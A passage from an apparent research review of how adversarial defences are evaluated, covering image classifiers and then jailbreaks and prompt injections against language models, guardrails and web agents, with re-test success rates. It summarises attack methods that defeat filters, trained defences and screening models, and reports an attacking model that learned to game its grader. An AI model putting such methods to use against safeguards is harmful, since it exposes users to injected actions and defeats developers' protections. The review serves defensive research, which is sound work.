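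The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, its best method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing method. A second, independent run reached 75%. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. The best agent-designed method succeeded in 100% of tests, compared with 82% for the best existing automated method after tuning.

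Most of the improvement came from combining parts of earlier attacks and adjusting their settings, and the agents did much worse without the collection of existing methods. The results are still relevant to defences, because Tramèr and colleagues also used only existing techniques to break all thirteen defences they examined.

The agent developed its attack on the screening model by working against that model, so this was an adaptive attack designed almost entirely by a machine. It developed the successful attack on SecAlign using other models and never adapted it to SecAlign, so that result is better evidence that agents can improve the standard attacks in a fixed suite. Neither target hid its gradients through an unusual design, so neither posed the problem that had stopped earlier agents in AutoAdvExBench.

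*Claudini* argues that such automated search should be the minimum test for a new defence, as Croce and Hein argued for AutoAttack in 2020. It would be a stricter minimum, because researchers cannot tune a defence in advance to attacks that do not exist yet. However, a failed search would be harder to interpret than a failed AutoAttack run. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model it tests, while an agent's result depends on the model behind it, the computation it can use and the ideas it tries.

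## Experiments that check whether an evaluation could have found a failure

An attack may fail only because it was weak, so researchers have developed ways to test the evaluation itself, including checklists of suspicious results and models with adversarial examples planted in them.

### A defence that passed the checklist

The simplest check is to look for the five warning signs listed in 2018, such as one-step attacks that succeed more often than iterative ones. According to Popovic and colleagues, researchers who proposed randomised defences began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that their gradients were sound.

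Popovic and colleagues found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during training how much to add. The paper that proposed the defence had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. They then attacked the noisy networks again using EOT, which averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step.

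| L∞ budget | No noise | Noise, ordinary PGD | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to raise robust accuracy by about five to ten percentage points under ordinary PGD, but lowered it by about three to six when the attack used averaged gradients. The same reversal occurred with every other noise placement tested and with a second network design. The networks were still fairly robust because of their adversarial training, but the noise had only made them harder to attack with ordinary PGD.

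The counterexample is weaker because Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the clean checklist and did not report running the five checks on their own networks, where a sign might have appeared. A clean checklist rules out only failures that produce one of the listed signs. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list, but acknowledge that this may still miss some cases.

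### Indicators of attack failure

The checklist uses only an attack's final results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) also looks at what happens while the attack runs. It presents a program that checks for six problems and suggests a remedy for each.

| Problem | How the program detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | BPDA |
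| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at nearby points | EOT |
| Discarded success | An earlier picture fooled the model, but the final one does not | Return the best picture found |
| Attack stopped too early | The best loss is still clearly improving in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Part of the defence ignored | The picture fools a simplified model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
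| Attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

The third problem was common. The PGD code in the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last image of a run even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations they already knew to be wrong, using 100 pictures for each. At least one indicator fired for every original evaluation. After they applied the remedies, the accuracy of a defensively distilled network fell from 95% to 1%, and none of the other six defences kept more than 9%. Two indicators still fired for k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that kept 9%. These warnings were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had already brought its accuracy close to zero.

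No indicator fired for an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%. But when Pintor and colleagues ran the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack on six other robust models, the last indicator fired for all six. Even with no limit on how much they could change a picture, the attacks failed on at least two of the ten pictures tested. Pintor and colleagues called these evaluations unreliable.

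The accuracy figures may still have been close to correct. One of the six models was by Rebuffi and others, and the best later attack on their leaderboard network lowered AutoAttack's figure by only 0.02 percentage points. An attack can work well within a small perturbation budget even if it gets stuck when allowed to make huge changes.

If no indicator fires, the attack has none of the six known problems on the pictures checked, but Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack might still lower the accuracy.

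### The binarization test

A tester can learn more by attacking a model that definitely has adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into the binarization test, which builds such a model out of the defence itself. For each test picture x, the tester takes these steps:

1. Remove the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into class scores, and keep all the other layers unchanged.
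2. Make 999 randomly altered copies of x that stay inside the budget, and one copy, x_b, that changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed.
3. Train a new last layer with only two classes. The original picture and the 999 copies belong to class 0, and x_b belongs to class 1. If the layer cannot separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the defence authors' own attack on the new model, starting from x. The attack succeeds if it finds any picture within the budget that the model puts in class 1.
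5. Repeat this for many pictures and report the share of successes as the test score.

If f* stands for the layers that stay and g for the new last layer, the two-class model h satisfies

$$h = g\circ f^*, \qquad h(x)=0, \qquad h(x_b)=1, \qquad \|x_b-x\|_\infty=\varepsilon$$

The copy x_b is within the budget and gets a different label from x, so every picture has at least one adversarial example. An attack that finds none has failed, however robust the original defence is. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

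They also scale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original layer's. Otherwise the test could miss faults like the one in defensive distillation, where very large logits made the gradients vanish. A new layer with ordinary logits would remove the fault before the attack ran.

#### Setting the difficulty

Even random guessing will find class 1 if it covers a large region around x_b, but a good attack may miss it if the region is tiny. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also try random pictures within the budget and compare their success rate with the attack's.

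They showed the effect on a defence by Mustafa and others, using three attacks that had reduced its accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they shrank the region around x_b, the test scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest attack's score stayed perfect. In this case, the test ranked the attacks correctly without requiring knowledge of the defence's true robustness.

They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack passes. Authors who do this could make the test too easy, so a score means little unless they also report how often random guessing succeeds.

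#### Results for thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences involved, but no one had yet broken the other two.

One of the two was a training method by Sarkar and others. Their attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the pictures in the test. This result led Zimmermann and colleagues to find a mistake in the code. Some layers adjust their values using averages that should stay constant after training, but the evaluation kept updating them, so the model changed during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues held the averages constant and ran 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack found an adversarial example for 100% of the pictures. The same attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy from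 the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

The other was a detector by Yang and others. Detectors need two versions of the test, because an attack could find the planted example while ignoring the detector. In the regular version, the detector accepts x_b, and the attack has to find a picture in class 1 that the detector also accepts. In the inverted version, the detector rejects x_b, and the attack has to find one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to do well on both.

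The original attack on Yang's detector scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that fools the classifier while imitating the internal features of an ordinary picture. The new attack scored 99% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

#### Passes and failures that mislead

The two evaluations that passed were also faulty. The evaluation of EMPIR, the defence that combines three networks, directed the attack away from the label the model had predicted instead of away from the correct label. If the model was already wrong, the attack could move it to the correct label. The two-class model always labels the original picture correctly, so this mistake never showed up in the test. For feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time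 even with 9,999 altered copies in class 0, so passing the test was weak evidence that the evaluation was sound.

All thirteen original evaluations were therefore faulty, and the test flagged eleven of them. The study does not show how often the test would wrongly flag a sound evaluation, because the sample included none.

Four of the later attacks that broke these defences also scored below 95%. The adversarial examples they found are still real, but the low scores suggest that a better attack could lower the remaining accuracy further. A pass shows that the attack can find a planted example in a model that shares most of the defence's layers, but the defence's own adversarial examples may be harder to find.

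In 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence. The original evaluation code passed for only 60% of the pictures, so they developed their stronger attacks. They also noted that the recognisable changes Fort and Lakshminarayanan had taken as a sign of robustness had appeared with ME-Net, which was only modestly robust.

Randomised defences are harder to test this way. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip a few pictures when testing mixup inference, and they attributed this to the defence's randomness. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that white-box defences should avoid randomness where possible, partly because deterministic defences are easier to evaluate.

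### Finding a known answer by brute force

A tester who can find an adversarial input by trying enough possibilities does not need to modify the model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used this approach to test attacks on language models. They tried up to a million different short sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) before each piece of Wikipedia text, and recorded what GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote next.

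Carlini and colleagues chose rare continuations, with a frequency of about one in a million, and used existing attacks to search for any sequence that produced them. For example, a model almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it will probably write a closing bracket if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [".

Each case required a model to produce a rare continuation, and brute force had found a solution to every one. The better of two attacks, ARCA, solved 11.1% of the cases, or 30.6% when given ten times as many tokens. ARCA had also made Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid harmful output, produce toxic text in at most 8% of attempts. This low rate cannot establish that Vicuna was robust, because ARCA failed on most of the solvable cases on an easier model. The results do not show that Vicuna was vulnerable either, since the rare continuations may have been harder to produce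 than toxic text.

### Training-time canaries

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) plant test cases before the model is trained. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors insert unusual records, called canaries, into the training data and check how much a model reveals about them.

Here, a canary is a training picture with a deliberately wrong label. The auditor trains a reference model and uses it to choose pictures that a small change might push into another class. Each picture gets the label of the most likely wrong class, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "dog". The auditor then trains the defended model with these canaries in place of the originals and checks which wrong labels it has learned. For those canaries, the auditor runs a targeted attack within the budget to try to make the model predict the true label.

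The auditor learns what share of the canaries the attack can reverse and how large a change each one needs. The table shows results for three forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with canaries making up 1% of the training data.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Wrong labels learned | Learned labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and others | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
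| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The three models have similar robust accuracy but differ considerably in how easily an attack reverses the canaries. For the method of Mądry and others, half the usual budget was enough to reverse 61.13% of the canaries. Jung and Szyller conclude that average figures can hide inputs that are much easier to attack.

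The auditor chose canaries that were expected to be weak and gave them false labels, and the attack then pushed the model back towards the right answer. The false labels alone may account for much of the gap between 36.82% and 91.10%, so the gap does not mean that ordinary pictures are more vulnerable than reported. When Jung and Szyller used random pictures and random wrong labels, the attack still reversed 80% of the wrong labels the model had learned, although there were only about 15 of these.

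The audit also does not guarantee that an attack can reverse a canary within the budget, so a low reversal rate could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. The binarization test avoids this ambiguity. The audit also requires retraining the model, so outside auditors need its training data and code.

#### Empirical and certified claims

A reported robust accuracy of 50% already implies that attacks succeed on half the pictures, so finding one more adversarial example, or a group of fragile canaries, does not refute it. The audit can only show that the average is a poor guide to the worst cases. A certificate is a stronger claim about a single picture, and one counterexample within the certified distance refutes it.

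Jung and Szyller tested two certified defences. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote, while CROWN-IBP calculates limits on how far the network's outputs can move. With smoothing, the average certified L2 distance was 0.449 for ordinary pictures and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, the average certified L∞ distance was 0.0459 for ordinary pictures and 0.0090 for canaries, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a certified distance of zero.

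The attack never reversed a canary within its certified distance, so the audit did not refute any certificate. The audit found pictures with weak guarantees or none, which is consistent with the guarantees being correct. The failed attacks do not prove the guarantees correct, because that depends on the mathematics and the code that implements it.

### What the defence could read

All the checks so far test for weaknesses in the attack or the model. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe an error that would remain even if the attack were perfect. They studied guardrails, separate programs that screen requests before a language model answers them. Attackers often disguise a harmful request, for example as a programming exercise. The test data contains both the disguised version and the plain request behind it, so the test code can mistakenly give the guardrail the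 plain request, which a guardrail in real use would never receive.

The researchers tested the guardrail WildGuard in front of two openly available models, with 100 harmful requests in each test. A blocked request never reaches the model, so they could count the guardrail's refusals and the model's own refusals separately.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
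|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first case, the attacker had moved the request into an image, which WildGuard cannot read. That can happen in real use, but the last case can only happen in a faulty test. It reduced the attack success rate to 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail read the disguised request.

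A stronger attack would not reveal this error, because the testers have shown the guardrail the plain request, and it can block that request no matter how well the attacker disguises it. The 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues warn testers about a different error, hiding the defence from the attacker.

#### Why some defences gain more than others

The largest change was for ECSO, a defence in which the model checks its own answer to a request that includes an image. If it finds the answer harmful, it writes a new one from a description of the image. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO seemed to lower the attack success rate by 63 percentage points when it could read the plain request. When it read what the attacker had sent, the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues collected these two results on different days, but when they repeated four of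 the comparisons in a single period, gaps of 23 to 49 points remained.

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the plain request made no significant difference to how well ECSO recognised harmful answers. Where the overall effect was large, most of it came from the step that writes the new answer. The model was now responding to the plain request instead of the disguised one, so the test no longer measured resistance to the attack.

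SemanticSmooth, which rewords a request several times and takes a majority vote on the answers, did not benefit from the error. It uses the extra text only to choose between answers it has already produced from the disguised request. On one model, it cut the success rate of an attack disguised as code from 57% to 2% with the correct text and to 3% with the plain request. A defence can therefore pass this check and still provide substantial protection, though attacks with a second disguise succeeded 30% to 49% of the time.

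Zhang and colleagues traced their own error to ECSO's published code, which has only one field for the request and so cannot distinguish the attacker's version from the plain one. They also examined a widely used benchmark and the code of four other projects. The mistake is easy to make with the benchmark because it stores the two versions side by side without marking which is which, but they did not find a published result that the mistake had inflated. They recommend keeping the two versions separate and documenting what each is for, as one of the projects, a detector, already does.

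## Defences for language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer has ruled out, such as giving instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Injections are most dangerous for agents, which may follow the instructions and send money, delete files or pass on private data. Papers on defences against these attacks usually report the attack success rate, so a lower rate means a more robust defence.

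Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### Why text is harder to test than images

Researchers can limit an attack on an image to changing each colour value by at most 8/255, but they have not agreed on an equivalent limit for text. Each study sets its own rules for what the attacker may write and how many attempts the attacker gets. More attempts can greatly increase the attacker's success rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6%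 with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Gradients are less useful for attacking language models than image models because text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a word by a small amount. The best-known gradient attack on language models, GCG, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to find a string of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues considered such attacks unreliable and used one against only one defence.

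Grading is also difficult, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, whereas a program can easily check whether a classifier's label has changed. Researchers often leave this judgement to another language model, which attacks can also fool. One of the attacking models that Nasr and colleagues trained learned to get high scores without revealing anything about the defence, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Faulty tests can also favour the defence, for example by showing a guardrail the plain request behind a disguised one.

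Skilled people often find text attacks that algorithms miss, whereas algorithms such as PGD find adversarial images far better than any person could. A thorough test of a language model's defence therefore needs human attackers, who are expensive and vary in ability.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues chose defences from four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks.
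- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that screen text for attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that occur in both runs.

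The researchers attacked these defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model learned from its successes and failures to write better attacks. In the automated search, a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers ran only the attacks they thought most likely to work.

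Eight of the defences protect agents from injections. The researchers tested these on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles everyday tasks such as messages and travel bookings while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The static attack is a single fixed template from the benchmark. The agents in the table ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, because Meta SecAlign is itself a model.

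| Defence | Static attack | Search attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

The re-testers measured all the figures, including those for the static attack. The paper that proposed Meta SecAlign reported 2% where they measured 5%. Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for Spotlighting as a rise in attack success from about 1% to over 95%, but the 1% comes from using Spotlighting together with Meta SecAlign. On Gemini, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence hardly helped even against an attack that wasn't adapted to it.

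The search succeeded against MELON more often when the attacker knew about the defence. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the success rate was 76% without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

The other four defences did no better. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. Reinforcement learning also defeated StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, the attack got past the detector every time, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence.

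Nasr and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the defences, because they mostly followed each original paper's test procedure and the procedures differ. PIGuard's 71%, for example, may overstate its robustness, because the search stopped after 800 queries and more effort might have raised the figure. PIGuard also roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. It raised the median number of queries before the attacker's first success from 13 to 46, which is still very few.

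#### People against the search

The researchers could compare people directly with the search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded on every one.

The comparison favours the crowd because many people attempted each case independently, while the search had a single run with no restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The results are good evidence that a large group finds attacks that one automated run misses, but weaker evidence that a typical skilled person beats the search.

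The competition also shows that a defence can make attacks harder without stopping them. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. A 0.4% success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

### What a static attack set measures

Nasr and colleagues attribute much of the gap between claimed and independently measured robustness to how researchers test these defences. Most papers use a fixed list of attacks that worked on older models, or run a general-purpose attack with little computation and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

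A static set of attacks can have a low success rate because the model already resists them without a defence. The AgentDojo template never succeeded against an undefended agent based on GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. Any defence tested on that model with the template would show a 0% attack success rate, even if the defence had no effect.

The test set may also resemble the examples used to build the defence. A filter trained on known injections can learn their typical wording and score well on a benchmark with similar wording. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers trained only on weak attacks such as FGSM, which stayed vulnerable to stronger ones.

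According to Narisetty and colleagues, readers misinterpreted static benchmark results, which measure resistance to a known list of attacks, as evidence of resistance to attackers in general. A low attack success rate may be accurate for the listed attacks but useless for predicting how well a defence will withstand actual attackers.

Testing on static sets does not explain every failure. Data Sentinel's designers trained it with adaptive attacks in mind and reported that it missed almost none of the adaptive and gradient attacks they tried. But their adaptive attacks were too weak, as were those originally used to test the thirteen image defences of 2020.

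### Experience as a safeguard

Researchers who have broken other people's defences do not always test their own more thoroughly. David Wagner, who broke defensive distillation with Carlini and co-wrote the studies of ten detectors and of the ICLR 2018 defences, also co-wrote StruQ, which Nasr and colleagues defeated with a reinforcement-learning attack. Chawin Sitawarin, another StruQ author, later developed their search attack. Wagner also co-wrote the paper on Meta SecAlign, which failed against the search attack and again in *Claudini*.

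One likely reason is that experience with image classifiers only partly carries over to language models. Gradients were the main tool for breaking image defences, but they work poorly on text. StruQ appeared in 2024, so it could not have been tested against every attack available in late 2025.

These cases are too few to show whether experienced authors do better on average, but they show that a defence needs independent testing even when its author has a record as an attacker. Sitawarin's part in the re-test is more encouraging, because it shows that a defence's author can help expose its weaknesses once a better attack exists.

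### Ten defences against a less informed attacker

The attackers in the 2025 study often had a lot of information, including filters' confidence scores. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for agents against a more limited attacker, who did not know which defence was in use and saw only how often each injection worked. A language model revised each injection over six rounds. The table gives the results on three parts of AgentDojo for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The last column is for runs without an attack.

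| Defence | Type | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompting | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
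| Progent | Limits actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

In several rows the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, partly because the study's rules required the language model to write a new injection even when an existing one worked better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher of the two figures is the fairer measure of each defence.

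The static attack never got past PIGuard, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. The 2025 study had measured 71%, though with a different model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), different tasks and far more queries. When Ma and colleagues also gave the attacking language model PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, the success rate fell to 23.4%. The new injections were better at passing the filter but worse at persuading the agent.

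Results also varied with how precise the user's request was. Against PIGuard, injections succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had fully specified the task and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with the other filters. A benchmark of mostly precise requests could therefore make a filter look better than it would be in ordinary use.

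The defence mattered less on some models. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time and the adaptive attack 1.8%. These rates were so low that tests on this model could not measure how much any defence added.

Members of the team had also helped to design PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE. They had no incentive to make PIGuard look weak, so its poor result is more convincing. ROPE's good result, however, was measured by some of its own designers.

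### Agents that use the web

Web agents click and type on web pages for a user. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked two kinds of web agent in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Computer-use agents see only a screenshot, while browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The attacker added a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice but led to a malicious site or download. An attack succeeded if the agent took the final harmful step, such as typing into a fake sign-in form, before the defence intervened.

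SnapGuard, which looks for injections in screenshots, did best against the fixed pop-ups, which succeeded 15.9% of the time with browser-use agents and 24.3% with computer-use agents. The researchers then let a language model rewrite each pop-up over up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and its responses, and the success rates rose to 80.6% and 78.3% respectively. Nearly all of SnapGuard's original alarms had come from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, so the low initial success rates had little to do with recognising malicious requests.

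Across all the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. Most of the defences had already failed against at least 87% of the fixed pop-ups, so adaptation was not the main reason for the high success rate.

Four of these defences stopped every attack when Zhang and colleagues tested them on browser-use agents with VPI-Bench, an older static set of pop-ups that state the malicious instruction openly. One of the four, the detector WARD-2B, let through 87.0% of the new fixed pop-ups. Neither set adapts to the defence, so changing the static set was enough to raise the share of attacks that got through from 0% to 87.0%. The new pop-ups assume a different threat model, since a screenshot does not show where the button leads. The older result may therefore be correct, but it does not generalise to the new pop-ups.

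The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The attacks' success rate on these pages fell to 0%, but the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups with computer-use agents and 76.7% with browser-use agents. The original detector had raised them on 1.1%. The main experiments used one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the agent. Attacks that worked on it usually worked on two other models too.

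#### BrowseSafe-Guard

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) presents both a benchmark and a defence, so its figures are self-reported. The team, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, built 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair differ only by an injection, and most of the injections came from real websites. The team used some of the pairs to train two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard. On HTML pages from the test set, the text detector had an F1 score of 98.29, where 100 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. It wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages.

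Collecting real injections and pairing the pages removes some common faults of static sets, such as letting a detector score well just by noticing that attacked pages cover different topics. But the injections are still a fixed list. Chen and colleagues showed the limits of such a list by attacking seven agents without the guard. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and on 30.66% to 95.41% after a program had revised them over up to 64 attempts. Replayed attacks can therefore greatly understate the danger to an unprotected agent, but these figures do not measure how well BrowseSafe-Guard resists adaptive attacks.

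The study also found that models often follow injections they can recognise. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while working on a task, the same model had correctly flagged that page in a separate detection test. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to use as an agent.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The best results came from defences that do not rely on recognising malicious text. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which actions the agent may take, and an ordinary program outside the model checks every action against them. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the rules would not allow a payment, whatever instructions the email contained. Progent reports a fall in the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In the paper's own tests, adaptive attacks succeeded between about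 0.5% and 4.2% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their adaptive attack targeted Progent's most vulnerable part, the language model that can widen the rules as the agent works. They ran the whole test three times and averaged the results.

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
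| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack on Progent succeeded slightly less often than the standard one, whereas adaptive attacks on filters and trained models had often succeeded more than 90% of the time. The workspace results do not measure Progent's effect, because the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. Excluding them, the average success rate is about 39% without a defence, 6% for the standard attack on Progent and 4% for the adaptive one, so the reduction does not depend on the workspace results.

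This is limited evidence of robustness. Narisetty and colleagues tested one handmade attack on a weak agent, with only eight user tasks per application. They suspect the attack was weak, because the wording meant to deceive the rule-writing model may also have made the agent less likely to obey, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack might still succeed. They also have an interest in the result, because they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on the same approach.

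*AutoDojo* supports their finding with a different attack and other models. Against Progent, the adaptive attack did no better than the static one on GPT-4o-mini, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it raised the success rate only from 1.5% to 3.6%. Ma and colleagues developed their injections using a cheaper rule-writing model than the one in the final test, so an attacker with access to the real system might do better. Their attack at least doubled the success rate against DRIFT on all five models. DRIFT also limits actions, but it relies on a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and an attacker can try to deceive that model.

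CaMeL writes a program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences of this kind because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of them had helped design CaMeL and knew the approach well, but their twelve results do not measure how robust such defences are. In *AutoDojo*, injections succeeded in fewer than 2% of cases against CaMeL on every model tested.

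These defences also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. With CaMeL, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 26.3% of its tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. Progent lowered that agent's completion rate by only a few points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced task completion under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many calls to a language model. An agent that does very little is hard to misuse, so a low attack success rate is more meaningful when the agent can still complete its tasks.

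Limits on an agent's actions also fail to stop some attacks. An attacker can use an injection to make the agent write a misleading summary, which requires no forbidden action, or try to reach their goal using only permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack restricted to permitted actions, which they name as their next experiment.

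## How much trust a defence author's own figure deserves

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that readers should presume a new defence is not robust until its authors show otherwise. They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding a mistake, without showing that the theorem is false, but anyone who doubts a defence usually has to produce working adversarial examples before others accept that its robustness figure is wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues think a serious fault in the evaluation should be enough reason to stop relying on the figure, even though the defence might still be robust.

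The best evidence for this presumption comes from re-tests of groups of defences. Attackers defeated all ten detectors in 2017. In 2018 they defeated six of the nine ICLR defences completely and a seventh partly, and in 2020 they defeated all thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues selected. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that papers in the last group contained long arguments that their results did not come merely from making attacks' optimisation fail, and that these arguments were wrong every time.

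### How little of the literature anyone has re-tested

Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it ended in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University's automatic continuation of the list (2026) had added another 2,806 by 1 September 2026. Both lists include attacks as well as defences, so they show only the size of the field.

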